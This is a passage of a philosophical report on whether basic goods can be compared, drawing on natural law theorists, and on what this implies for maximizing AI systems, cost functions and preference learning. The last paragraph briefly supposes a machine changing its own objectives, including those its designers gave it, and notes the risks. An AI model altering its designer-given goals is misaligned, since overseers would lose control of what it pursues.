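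This argument also depends on the hidden premise. Jane can think relief is better overall and still have a reason to buy the house, because the holidays are good and relief would not provide them. Suppose a point of knowledge is worth half a point of friendship. A then scores 3.5 and B scores 2.5, but B still has two more points of knowledge, so someone who chooses B has a reason, though not a sufficient one. Hurka made a similar point about regret.

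Grisez's own account of wrongdoing allows for outweighed reasons. He says that people can know which option is morally better and still choose the other because it offers more self-fulfilment. McKim and Simpson likewise suggested that relief is better from an impartial point of view and the house from Jane's selfish one. Boyle and colleagues answered that the two points of view would then be incommensurable. They added that a consequentialist must explain why Jane should adopt the impartial view, and that an appeal to the greatest impartial good would persuade only someone who had already adopted it. This is a serious problem for consequentialism as a complete theory of what to do, but a person could rank outcomes impartially without solving it.

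Koons also objects that the argument, even if sound, would apply only where people choose freely. The philosopher Robert Kane thinks that only the few choices that shape a person's character are free in the required sense. Koons admits that this view fits badly with everyday experience, in which we seem to choose freely all the time. But a single case in which reason requires a person to prefer an instance of one good to an instance of another would refute the claim that goods are never comparable.

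His next objection is that people can choose freely between ranked options if they do not know the ranking. A student might choose freely between two universities without realizing that one would be much better for her. Risk could also leave a choice open, since a ranking of outcomes does not determine a ranking of gambles on them.

Grisez has a partial answer to the point about ignorance. If the student chooses the worse university because she doesn't know that it is worse, she has made a mistake rather than done something wrong. A moral theory must also explain how people *knowingly* do wrong. Koons suggests that people are to blame if they could have recognized that the other option was better, and we could reasonably have expected them to. Jane has some control over whether she thinks about her family's holidays or about the famine. On this account, which Koons finds in Aquinas, she is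 free because she could have seen her options differently. This would explain culpable thoughtlessness, but not how someone could see clearly that relief is better and still buy the house. Explaining that requires appealing to the reasons that remain after they have been outweighed.

### An argument from voting theory

Koons also considers an argument of his own for incomparability. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings into one ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. We could treat each good as a vote for whichever option has more of it, and ask whether any rule combines these votes into a complete ranking of the options.

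Suppose the rule depends only on which option has more of each good, not on how much more. Options A and A-plus both have more friendship than B and less knowledge, so the rule must treat the two comparisons alike. If it ranks A and B as equal, it must also rank A-plus and B as equal. But then A and A-plus are equal, although A-plus dominates A. The rule can therefore produce a complete ranking only if it always gives priority to friendship, or always to knowledge, when the two conflict.

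Most pluralists want neither. They can avoid the result by considering how much of each good is at stake, so that a large gain in friendship outweighs a small loss of knowledge but a small gain does not outweigh a large loss. To do this, they must compare some differences in value. Koons adds that the theorem would rule out only a complete ranking anyway, and that a partial one might still settle many choices.

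### Shea's evidence that goods are sometimes comparable

Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, argues for partial rankings from within natural law theory. He agrees that the basic goods are irreducible and have no common unit. Like Chang, he distinguishes this from the claim that they cannot be compared, and he thinks people can often compare them. He does so by how much something contributes to a person's well-being, and he means these comparisons to hold other things being equal, not in every possible case.

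One of his examples is a person with a sudden, life-threatening illness who can either go to dinner with a friend or seek treatment at a hospital. Health is plainly more important than friendship here. But the new natural law theorists can explain this case without ranking the two goods, because dying would also end the person's friendships, and a friend will forgive a missed dinner.

In another example, a sadistic captor makes his prisoner choose between two injuries. One would destroy much of the prisoner's mental functioning, such as his ability to use language, form memories or relate to other people. The other is a severe bodily injury that would leave him unable to walk or see. Shea expects most people to choose the bodily injury, and thinks this is because mental flourishing matters more than physical flourishing. The mental injury would also damage several other goods, since a person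 without language or memory loses much of friendship and work. But this doesn't make the bodily injury better by inclusion, because a prisoner with the mental injury could still walk and see.

Shea's most useful examples compare goods when neither depends on the other. Making peace with a former best friend contributes more to someone's life than reading the day's news, though the news provides some knowledge. If nobody could compare friendship with knowledge, this ordinary judgment would be false or meaningless. Natural law theorists cannot easily dismiss such judgments, because they claim to base their theory on what people ordinarily know about morality.

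The new natural law theorists could say that such judgments are about moral priority, not value. Grisez and colleagues give religion a special role in a good life. They think people achieve harmony with the source of morality whenever they choose right over wrong, so a religious commitment can unify everything a person does. They also recognize "natural priorities" among our interests in the goods. For example, people choosing between right and wrong should make their actions fit their conscience, not the reverse.

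New natural law theorists insist that these priorities do not make any good better than the others, since no good prevails in every choice. For example, a girl running to a playground may stop to help a confused old man out of a busy street simply because she wants him to be safe. She acts well for the sake of his life, without thinking about conscience.

Shea answers that these priorities cover too few cases and do not explain, for instance, why reconciling with a friend matters more than reading the news. He also thinks it is backwards to explain priority among goods by moral requirements, because natural law theory is supposed to derive moral requirements from facts about what is good for people. If religion has priority, the most natural reason is that it contributes more to human flourishing. This second objection is less conclusive, since a moral requirement might come from considering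 all the goods together without ranking any of them.

His other answer is stronger. The prisoner is asking which injury would leave him better off, and a theory of moral priority doesn't answer that because it is about which injury it would be wrong to choose.

Finnis explains this claim in terms of what is good for a person. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, he writes that each basic good "can reasonably be regarded as the most important" when we focus on it. A scholar may put truth first and see play as frivolous. Choosing this life makes truth more important *for her*, given her temperament and abilities, but it doesn't make truth better than play in itself.

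Shea thinks this is correct for some choices, such as a monk's decision to give up most conversation for prayer. But infants have no life plans, and their parents can still judge that they need physical care more than beautiful music. We also criticize life plans for putting goods in the wrong order. A man who spends every free hour on video games and neglects his children has a consistent but bad plan. The new natural law theorists can say that he has wronged his children, so the example alone does not show that friendship ranks above play. Shea's other example, a woman so devoted to fitness that she neglects every serious intellectual interest, supports him better, because she may not be wronging anyone else.

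### Conflicting duties

Shea's second argument is that we need to compare goods to explain which of two duties is stronger. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but on the way there he learns that his son has been badly hurt and needs to go to hospital. He ought to break the promise. Shea says this is partly because the son's life and health matter more than the goods at stake in the move. He claims only that such comparisons are sometimes a necessary part of the best explanation. He thinks they are never enough to settle what is right, since intentions, the kind of action and the circumstances also matter.

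Robert George had discussed a similar conflict, in which a golfer sees a child drowning in a pond. He can save her without danger, but he will not be able to finish his round if he does. George agrees that he must save her, but denies that this is because life is a weightier good than play. He thinks the Golden Rule settles the matter, since the golfer would want someone to save him if he were drowning.

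Shea concedes that this answer shows that not every choice between incomparable goods is arbitrary. But he objects that it leaves out the obvious explanation, that the child's life is worth more than the rest of the game. He also asks why the Golden Rule requires the rescue. If the child were swimming happily and wanted the golfer to join her because that would be more fun, the rule would not require him to abandon his round. The rule and the golfer's sacrifice are the same in both cases, but the child stands to lose much more when her life is in danger.

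George could say that to apply the Golden Rule, the golfer only has to consider what he would want in the child's place, and need not compare life with play. He would want to be rescued in the first case and would not expect a playmate in the second. But unless what he would want is arbitrary, we can ask what makes it reasonable.

### Whether feelings and commitments can do the ranking

Finnis dealt with this problem in a 1997 essay, "Commensuration and Public Reason", which Koons quotes. He accepts that applying the Golden Rule requires people to compare benefits and burdens, and that they cannot do this by reason. They must instead consult their own feelings towards the goods and evils involved, as they remember or imagine them. The golfer knows from his feelings that he would hate drowning far more than losing an hour of golf.

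Koons objects that feelings guide us rationally only as evidence. A hiker's unease about a rope bridge is a reason to turn back because the bridge may be unsafe. Once she learns that it is safe, her unease is no longer a reason to turn back. Similarly, the golfer's horror of drowning is a good guide if drowning really is worse than losing an hour of golf. If neither is worse, Koons thinks the difference in the golfer's feelings is an illusion.

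This goes too far for some choices. Someone who likes the sea more than the hills has a good reason to go to the beach, even if neither holiday is better in itself. But feelings do not seem to explain the golfer's duty. If he loved golf so much that he would rather drown than have anyone interrupt a round, he would still have to save the child. Finnis could reply that the golfer's feelings are disordered, or that the golfer must also consider the child's feelings. The first reply requires a standard for how strongly we should feel about different goods, which looks like a ranking. The second requires a way to compare two people's feelings.

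Koons also points out that feelings may conflict. A woman choosing between careers in law and music may feel more drawn to law now, expect more pleasure from music, and think she would regret giving up law more than giving up music. If desire, pleasure and the avoidance of regret are just further considerations that nobody can compare, adding them does not help her choose.

He raises a similar problem for commitments. *Free Choice* describes a choice as setting a priority that will stand unless the person "alters it by a subsequent choice". Suppose a pianist who has decided to put music before everything else now wants to spend the winter skiing. If she may change her priorities whenever she likes, her earlier decision gives her no reason to stay at home. She might value keeping to her plans, but on the new natural law view, consistency would be one more good she cannot rank against the others.

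Commitments can bind people more firmly than Koons allows. Grisez and colleagues say that a couple who have children are morally required to organize much of their lives around raising them. A promise to another person gives that person a claim that the promiser cannot cancel alone. In these cases, though, a moral duty settles the choice. The pianist's commitment is a private plan, and the new natural law theorists still have to explain why dropping it would be unreasonable and not just surprising. They could point out that nobody achieves much in music or anything else without sticking to a plan, but this gives her a reason to stay at home only if what she would achieve is worth the skiing she would miss.

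Finnis also says that reason directs us to all the basic goods together, an ideal that he and his colleagues call *integral human fulfilment*. Koons thinks Finnis thereby concedes the argument, because the tenth hour of play in a day is worth less than the first hour of work, so a balanced day is better than one spent entirely on play. If reason requires balance, it sometimes requires us to give up some of one good for more of another. Grisez and colleagues deny that integral fulfilment is a "supergood" above the basic goods, and describe it as the realization of all the goods in all people, which no action can bring about. They can therefore use it to condemn contempt for any basic good, but it is less clear how it lets them say that ten hours of play are too many without comparing the last hour with what it displaces.

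### Classical hierarchies of goods

Classical natural law theorists, who stay closer to Aquinas, have always ranked the basic goods. According to Shea, most of them put knowledge and the other goods of reason highest, because they consider reason the highest part of human nature. *Ethics Without God?* describes how followers of Aquinas also order the other goods by their relation to God, whom they consider the ultimate end of human life. Grisez and colleagues reject a single natural end of this kind because they think it is incompatible with free choice. They also deny that we can derive what we ought to do from facts about human nature alone.

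Koons defends a hierarchy based on levels of being, in which intellectual life is higher than the life of the senses, and a share in the life of God is higher than both. Goods at different levels correspond to each other, so that scientific knowledge fulfils the intellect as seeing and hearing fulfil an animal's senses. He concludes that scientific knowledge is better than sense perception. Even if he is right, ranking kinds of goods does not rank the options in every choice, since few people would give up their sight to learn one more theorem in geometry.

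Koons's other proposal does apply to particular choices. He says that the new natural law theorists already compare better and worse instances of the same good, and that we can use these comparisons across goods. A nearly perfect instance of one good is better, other things being equal, than an instance of another so slight that it hardly exists. A life with excellence in some activities is therefore better than one spent deliberately avoiding everything one could do well. He explains this by saying that excellence in painting "subsumes" the value of mediocre singing. This seems doubtful, since a great painter who never sings has no share in the good of music. But we can accept the ranking without the explanation, just as we agreed without one that Mozart was more creative than Chang's very bad painter.

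In a later article, *Value Incommensurability in Natural Law Ethics* (2023), Shea argues that natural law ethics must deny that the basic goods have a common unit, but need not deny that people can compare them. A natural law theorist can say that friendship and knowledge are both basic, and neither is a means to the other or to some third thing, but still rank a close friendship above knowing a trivial fact.

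### Rejecting consequentialism without denying rankings

The new natural law theorists might worry that any ranking of goods would lead back to consequentialism. If a child's life outweighs a game of golf, someone could argue that five lives outweigh one, and that a surgeon may therefore kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. A participant in the University at Buffalo discussion asks how the theory could keep its rule against intentionally destroying a basic good if some instances of goods rank above others.

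Koons replies that the worry rests on a logical mistake. Consequentialism implies that outcomes are comparable, so if they are not comparable, consequentialism is false. But outcomes could be comparable even if consequentialism is false, just as an animal can be a mammal even if it is not a whale.

There are several other reasons for rejecting consequentialism. Many people find it plausible in itself that some actions, such as killing the patient, are wrong even when they would have the best results. John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Someone may accept a painful operation to be healthy later, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. If one person suffers so that another can benefit, nobody has been compensated. Bernard Williams argued that consequentialism threatens people's integrity. In one of his examples, a chemist who opposes chemical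 weapons could take a job developing them, and a more enthusiastic researcher will take it if he refuses. Consequentialists seem to treat his deepest convictions as just one more factor in the calculation.

Consequentialists have answers to all three objections, but none of the objections depends on incomparability. A person can believe that five deaths are worse than one and that the surgeon must still not kill, because she can rank outcomes while accepting limits on how people may bring them about. Shea takes this position when he says that comparing goods is never enough to show that an action is right.

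Incomparability alone would not make it wrong for the surgeon to kill the patient. If five lives and one life could not be ranked, the surgeon could not justify the killing by saying that it produced more good, but nobody could object that it produced less good either. To forbid the killing, new natural law theorists need their separate rule against intentionally destroying a basic good, which applies whether or not the outcomes can be ranked.

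## Which premise the objection to a maximizing AI needs

The new natural law theorists aimed their argument at consequentialists, but it seems to apply to machines as well. A *maximizing AI* is a system that chooses the action with the highest score, or expected score, on one scale. If Finnis is right that the instruction to maximize net good is senseless, it is also senseless when given to a computer.

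New natural law theorists do not seem to have published this objection to AI themselves, but their writings contain the parts of it. A reconstruction from Grisez and Finnis runs:

1. A maximizing AI chooses whatever scores highest on one scale.
2. The score can justify a choice only if it measures how much good each option contains.
3. The basic goods are irreducibly different and have no common unit, and no option is better than another that offers something different.
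4. So there is no total of good for the score to measure.
5. So the score cannot justify the machine's choices.

Grisez accuses consequentialists of mistaking their own weights for facts about the options. That mistake could also explain why such a machine might seem to work. A programmer who counts every point of friendship double would be making the same mistake, and the machine would repeat it in every decision.

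Tasioulas (2022), a value pluralist, makes the closest published argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, though he does not present it as natural law. He criticizes the view that the right action is whichever one best fulfils human preferences, which he finds in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and suspects is close to a default among leading figures in AI. He objects that incommensurability "calls into question the availability of some optimizing function" that would identify the single best option. His list of goods, which includes understanding, friendship and play, closely resembles Grisez's. But he thinks that some options are better than others. Teaching might be a better career than surgery for a particular person, even if no career is the best of all for her. He therefore relies on a partial ranking, whereas Finnis denies nearly all rankings.

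### Five designs and what each one assumes

The third step of the reconstruction combines three claims: goods are plural, they have no common unit, and they have no ranking. Which of these matters depends on how the machine chooses.

| How the machine chooses | What its designers assume | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes pleasure alone | Nothing else is good in itself | Plurality |
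| Maximizes a weighted sum of several goods | The goods have fixed exchange rates | No weights are correct |
| Follows a complete ranking of certain outcomes | Every pair of outcomes has an order | Incomparability |
| Maximizes an expected score | Outcomes also have definite distances between them | Incomparability, or the lack of a cardinal scale |
| Takes any option that is not worse than another | Some options are worse than others | None of these; it survives incomparability |

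Suppose a machine that controls a town's water supply aims to maximize pleasure. Tasioulas mentions the possibility of a government putting a happiness drug into the water, and this machine would do so if the drug worked. A pluralist can object that the residents would be pleased but would no longer achieve or understand much. She has to compare goods to make this objection, because she is claiming that the town was better off before. The new natural law theorists would find that harder to claim. If the drugged town has some inner peace that the undrugged town lacks, they cannot call either town better, so they would have to object instead that the machine wrongs people by drugging them without their consent.

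*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a self-driving car's planner that scores each available path on safety, comfort, progress, staying in lane and energy use, with lower scores being better, and takes the path with the lowest weighted total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgment. If no exchange rate between a pedestrian's risk and a passenger's comfort is correct, the total does not measure how good or bad a path is. The planner can still rank some paths correctly, because a path that is safer than another and no worse in any other respect gets a lower total at any positive weights.

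A weighted sum can also go wrong when the goods have a correct ranking. Suppose one life has 10 points of friendship and no knowledge, a second has 10 points of knowledge and no friendship, and a third has 4 points of each. Someone might reasonably rank the balanced life first. But if a point of knowledge counts for *w* points of friendship, the three lives score 10, 10*w* and 4 + 4*w*. The balanced life beats the first only if *w* is above 1.5, and the second only if *w* is below 2/3, so no weight puts it on top. Multiplying each life's friendship points by its knowledge points does, since the results are 0, 0 and 16. The weighted sum fails here because it assumes a fixed exchange rate, and a critic can reject that assumption without denying that the goods share a scale.

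A machine needs neither weights nor units if it only has to rank outcomes and the outcome of each action is known in advance. It can follow the rule "friendship first, with knowledge to break ties". A critic can object that this rule is wrong, but not on the ground that the goods lack a common unit. To show that *every* such machine makes a mistake, the critic has to claim that some goods are incomparable, because a complete ranking would then order a pair that has no order. Classical natural law theorists, who according to Shea need not deny that the basic goods are comparable, could not make this objection.

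*The Specification Trap* (2025) overlooks this difference. It argues from Berlin's pluralism that no consistent utility function can completely represent human values, because a utility function puts all outcomes in one order and Berlin denied that values have a common measure. But outcomes can be ordered without a common measure, and Berlin ranked ignorance below compulsory schooling. The argument works only if some outcomes are incomparable, which Berlin may not have believed. The paper adds that anyone who writes such a function must weight values arbitrarily, leave some out, or let the ordering change with the context and so become inconsistent. But an ordering can change with the context without being inconsistent. Someone can consistently put loyalty before justice over a parking offence but not over embezzlement.

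### Why risk requires more than an order

Most machines cannot predict exactly what their actions will lead to. Suppose a medical system has to recommend a treatment for a patient's injured leg. The best outcome is walking normally, the middle one is walking with a stick, and the worst is being unable to walk. Physiotherapy guarantees the middle outcome, while surgery offers an even chance of the best or the worst.

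If the outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0, surgery has an expected score of 5 and physiotherapy has 6, so physiotherapy is better. If they are worth 10, 4 and 0, surgery still has an expected score of 5 but physiotherapy has 4, so surgery is better. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so a machine that knows only the order can't tell which treatment to recommend.

Some risky choices need less information. The order of outcomes is enough to show that an operation with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome beats one with a 50 percent chance, if both otherwise lead to the worst. Koons also describes a scale between an order and a full cardinal measure, which ranks the differences between outcomes without measuring their size. If the step from the worst outcome to the middle one is bigger than the step from the middle to the best, physiotherapy beats an even gamble. But that ranking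 can't settle every gamble. If surgery has a 70 percent chance of success, for an expected score of 7, it beats a middle outcome worth 6 and loses to one worth 8, although the lower step is bigger in both cases.

The lack of a cardinal scale is therefore a more serious problem for real machines than for the imaginary one that knows all the outcomes. Koons thinks nearly every choice involves risk, because we must at least decide when to stop deliberating, and further thought might always turn up something important. A machine that has to decide whether to act or keep computing is in the same position.

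Defenders of expected scores can reply that a cardinal scale doesn't have to come from measurement. It can come from ranking gambles, as with the novelist and her three possible years, if the rankings are consistent in certain ways. If it is correct to prefer physiotherapy to an even gamble, and there is a correct preference about every other gamble, the numbers follow from those preferences. A critic who accepts that outcomes are comparable must then say that some gambles on them are not. That is plausible, since many people are sure that walking with a stick is better than not walking but have no idea what risk of not walking they should accept for a chance of full recovery. But the objection then still depends on incomparability, between gambles rather than outcomes.

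### Choosing what is not worse

Sen's distinction between optimizing and maximizing suggests that a machine could cope with unranked options by maximizing, which requires only an option that is not worse than any alternative. In the old story, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to prefer either. If the haystacks are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so an optimizing donkey would have nothing to choose. A donkey that maximized in Sen's sense could eat from either but could not choose to starve, because starving is worse than both.

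Philosophers who think that only a comparison can justify a choice may doubt that choosing between incomparable options is ever justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nien-hê Hsieh answers that even they have no reason to reject Sen's standard. The encyclopedia also describes a stricter rule from Isaac Levi, which allows an option only if it is the best in at least one relevant respect. Sen's standard allows all three lives with friendship and knowledge, at least if dominance is the only source of rankings. Levi's rule forbids the balanced life because it comes first in neither good. Two machines that both accept incomparability could therefore behave quite differently.

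A machine that follows Sen's standard also risks ending up with a worse option than it started with. Suppose it has A-plus, which is better than A, and can exchange it for B, and later exchange B for A. Neither exchange is for something worse, so it may make both and end up with A when it could have kept A-plus. John Broome thinks it isn't puzzling for a person to do this after changing her mind, and Hsieh points out that a career goes well only if one sticks to it. These replies suit people better than a program that trades for its owner. Its designers could add a rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. The program would then have to remember its past choices, but that is a small burden compared with losing its owner's money.

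Such a machine is more useful when more pairs of options can be ranked. The new natural law theorists hold that a better option must include everything good in the worse one. A machine that followed this premise could save two children instead of five others. Its choices would be coherent, but its ranking would give almost no guidance.

Tasioulas thinks that when several sentences for a crime are reasonable and none is best, some variation between judges is acceptable, although critics of "noise" in human judgment treat it as error. He also suggests that we may have good reason to leave such choices to people, because people develop their characters by making them. This argument is about who should choose, and it does not show that a machine would choose badly. Tasioulas argues separately for human judges even where there is one correct answer, because being sentenced by a robot would damage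 the reciprocity between citizens.

### Scores that only represent choices

A maximizing AI might not require goods to add up to a total. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argued that if an ethical system ranks all possible human histories completely and consistently, we can express it by giving each history a number. The paper includes rule-based systems, in which a history where somebody breaks a rule gets a lower number. On this view, the numbers show only the order of the histories, like house numbers on a street. Number 40 is further along than number 20, but it does not contain twice as much of anything.

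The claim is a little too strong, because Debreu showed that no such numbers exist for a ranking that always puts one continuously varying good before another. The claim also doesn't cover rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked. But where the numbers exist, we can use them to answer the second step of the natural law objection, because the machine's score can be useful without measuring an amount of good.

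Koons similarly distinguishes the claim that numbers can represent a rational person's choices from the claim that the choices are rational because of what the numbers measure. He sees little reason to believe the second claim. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, two founders of decision theory, defended the first, and their followers argue that a person whose choices fit no such numbers can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Koons says this argument shows only that people need some permissible weighting of goods, not that there is one correct weighting. The new natural law theorists already let people adopt their own priorities, so the argument does not refute them.

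The reply from representation answers the charge that the machine is incoherent, but not the charge that it has the wrong priorities. We could also use numbers to represent the choices of a machine that consistently ranked tidy lawns above human lives. We would still want to know why it ranked lawns so highly, and the numbers would not explain the ranking.

Building an agent is also different from describing one. An economist who assigns numbers to a shopper's preferences is describing choices she would have made anyway, whereas a self-driving car's cost function produces its choices. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* accordingly treats the utility function as part of a machine's design and holds its human creators responsible for it. Even so, the score doesn't have to be what makes a choice right. The engineers could first decide, for good reasons, how much discomfort passengers should accept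 for a pedestrian's safety, and then write a cost function to match. If they only adjusted the weights until the car drove smoothly, they would have no ethical reason for the score.

The new natural law theorists might accept some scores of the first kind. In a passage Koons quotes, Finnis says that once a person *or a society* has reasonably committed itself to certain priorities, it can often measure benefits and disadvantages by them. If a hospital's board agrees after public discussion to put the sickest patients first, a program that ranks patients accordingly applies the board's commitment, without any claim about which patient's treatment contains the most good. The objection therefore seems to be more about what people believe a score measures than about using one. It would apply to a designer who said that the program had calculated the greatest net good, but not necessarily to one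 who said that it followed the hospital's policy.

### Why the rule against killing needs another premise

As with the surgeon, incomparability alone would not forbid a machine to kill one patient to save five. The simplest way to get from incomparability to the new natural law theorists' rule against intentional killing is:

1. No other good outweighs a human life.
2. It is wrong to destroy a life intentionally unless some other good outweighs it.
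3. So it is always wrong to destroy a life intentionally.

Incomparability supports only the first premise. The second is a separate moral principle, and it can't rest on the general idea that giving up a good requires an outweighing reason. A woman who spends the afternoon playing chess gives up the chance to visit a friend, and on the new natural law view nothing outweighs the visit. Yet nobody thinks she has done wrong. The principle therefore has to treat destroying a good differently from not pursuing it. That is a claim about actions and intentions, so people who rank every outcome can accept it too.

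Designers could apply the rule by removing all forbidden actions before the machine compares the rest, which works with any of the five designs. They could also try to put the rule into the score by subtracting 1,000 points for every killing. But the machine would then kill one person if it gained more than 1,000 points by doing so. It would also kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two, because it would lose 1,000 points instead of 2,000.

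A larger penalty that covers only the machine's own killings would avoid both results, but it would also count against acts that only risk a death. Suppose the penalty is a billion points, and a self-driving ambulance has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian on the way to a patient. The expected penalty is 1,000 points, so the ambulance makes the trip only if the trip is worth more than that. The new natural law theorists would not count such an accident as intentional killing, so a score that matched their rule would have to distinguish deaths the machine intends from deaths it only risks.

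It is unclear, however, what a machine intends. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that if utility-maximizing machines have intentions, they intend only to maximize utility. If they have no intentions, we must attribute the intention behind their actions to their designers. On the first view, it is hard to say which deaths are intentional, because the machine does everything to maximize utility. On the second, the rule applies to the designers, and whether they broke it depends on whether they meant the machine to kill. There may be a better account, such as one that counts a death as intended if the machine's plan would fail without it. But this is a question about the nature of action, which no theory of how goods compare will answer.

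### Machines that learn from people's choices

Designers often obtain the score by asking people to choose between pairs of options and training a system to predict their choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this usually forces people to state a preference even when they have none. It concludes that the current procedure for aligning AI with human values is "flawed from the start" and can make a fully rational person look irrational.

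Suppose people choosing between options A and B pick each half the time because they find the two incomparable. They also split evenly between A-plus and B, but they always pick A-plus over A. No single set of scores fits these choices. The even splits suggest that A and A-plus each have the same score as B, so they should have the same score as each other, but people never choose A over A-plus. A system that assumes everything has a score will treat the mismatch as human error.

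Wang raises a similar problem. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have had no preference until she thought about it more. (Wang calls options "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equal, which is close to what this report calls "incomparable".) According to Wang, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a related point in 2024 and proposed aligning AI with the norms of particular roles, such as assistant, instead of with preferences. Wang replies that these norms can conflict too. For example, an assistant that should be both honest and kind may face a choice that its role doesn't settle.

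One remedy is to let people answer "I can't compare these". Wang doubts that most people could distinguish this from being unsure or from finding the options equally good, and worries that relying on a few experts who can would be undemocratic. The small improvement test might help, since people can say whether a slightly improved A is better than B without knowing any philosophy, but it cannot rule out that they are unsure.

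*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead proposes giving the machine a list of scores for each outcome, one for each of a person's utilities. This avoids inventing an exchange rate between them, but the machine then needs some other way to choose. The usual method is to find the options that no other option dominates, called the *Pareto front*. Wang points out that this leaves too much unranked. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the front, because the cake is better in one respect, yet people do not find that choice hard.

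Wang suggests giving a machine several scoring systems with slightly different weights and letting it rank one option above another only if every system does. For example, a point of knowledge might be worth half a point of friendship in one system and two and a half in another.

| Option (friendship, knowledge) | Knowledge counts 0.5 | Knowledge counts 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (3,1) | 3.5 | 5.5 |
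| A-plus (3,2) | 4 | 8 |
| B (1,3) | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Deep friendship (100,1) | 100.5 | 102.5 |
| Slight friendship (1,2) | 2 | 6 |

The systems rank A and B differently, and also A-plus and B, so the machine treats both pairs as hard choices. They all rank A-plus above A and the deep friendship above the slight one. The machine can therefore recognize incomparability and still make obvious comparisons that it would have to give up if it relied on dominance alone. Wang presents this as a concept and did not test it. Someone would also have to choose the range of weights, and the machine will miss hard choices if the range is too narrow and find them everywhere if it is too wide.

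### Whether incomparability limits what AI can do

McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* summarizes a 2025 article in *AI & Society* that draws broader conclusions. He thinks choices between very different values could slow the automation of work such as law, where people must weigh justice against efficiency. A system that excelled at other tasks but could not resolve these choices rationally would be "super-ish" rather than superintelligent, and harder to align with human values.

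McCay says nobody can meaningfully compare the values in such choices "by a single metric", which could mean that they have no common unit or that they can't be ranked. His conclusions depend on which he means. If a judge can correctly decide how much delay a fairer trial is worth, a machine could in principle learn to make the same decision without a common unit. If there is no correct answer, the judge can't find one either, so the machine is no worse at the job. Incomparability would give people an advantage only if they could respond to it rationally in a way that machines could not.

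A reader commenting on the post argues that incommensurable values would paralyse us, since every action has some chance of trading one such value for another. This assumes that we must compare expected values before we can act, which Sen's standard doesn't require. The reader also argues that we should act as if values were commensurable, because otherwise we have no reason to choose one thing over another. But friendship and knowledge could be commensurable at many different exchange rates. If a point of knowledge might be worth half a point of friendship or two and a half, assuming that one of these rates is right doesn't tell us whether to choose A or B.

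McCay wants models to recognize when they face incommensurable values and proposes a sort of Turing test for this. A 2026 follow-up post, *an incommensurability benchmark*, connects this with a claim by the AI company Anthropic that people are still better than its models at research judgment, including deciding which problems matter. The post asks what a good benchmark would look like. Wang's argument suggests that it could not just record what a model chooses, because people and machines may choose the same way whether they find two options incomparable, find them equal or are unsure. A benchmark might also require reasons, but a model could have learned to repeat the reasons people usually give.

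### How closely current systems fit the five designs

The self-driving car is the closest of Wang's examples to a system that simply maximizes a weighted sum. The objection that no weights are correct applies to it directly, but Wang does not recommend handing every hard choice to the driver, which would be dangerous at high speed.

Wang's other main example is a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how to allocate donated livers. One policy they considered ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone has set the penalty, a program can apply the policy to every liver, and no hard choices arise. To compare policies, the researchers simulated hundreds of them and recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. They eliminated policies that others dominated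 and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The same system thus uses a weighted sum for patients and a partial ranking for policies. The researchers do not claim that one penalty is objectively correct, which is the claim a natural law theorist could object to.

Large language models are harder to classify. Wang argues that a model recommending Lisbon isn't really choosing between cities, because it has no holiday of its own to plan and is only predicting text one piece at a time. This argument is less reassuring when the model can also book the flight, since the traveller ends up in Lisbon whether or not the model compared the cities. But it means we cannot assume that such a model scores each action and takes the one with the highest score.

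Training does use scores. Wang says that developers balance objectives such as accuracy and good behaviour in reward models, which combine them into one number used to reward or penalize a system's outputs. *Constitutional AI* trains a system to follow written principles, and *The Specification Trap* describes its use of ordinary language for them as an attempt to avoid numerical weights. Wang replies that training still settles trade-offs between the principles with a single score. If so, training resembles a maximizer of expected score more closely than the finished model does. Critics of maximization could object to how developers chose the score, but they would need separate evidence about how the model itself makes decisions.

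Wang finds no study showing that language models can identify incomparable options. Even if a machine could, Wang thinks it would probably just pick one, whereas people often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen likewise thought that people set their own priorities in choosing. A machine could do the same only if it could change its own objectives, including those its designers gave it, and Wang thinks it is unclear whether the benefits would be worth the risks.
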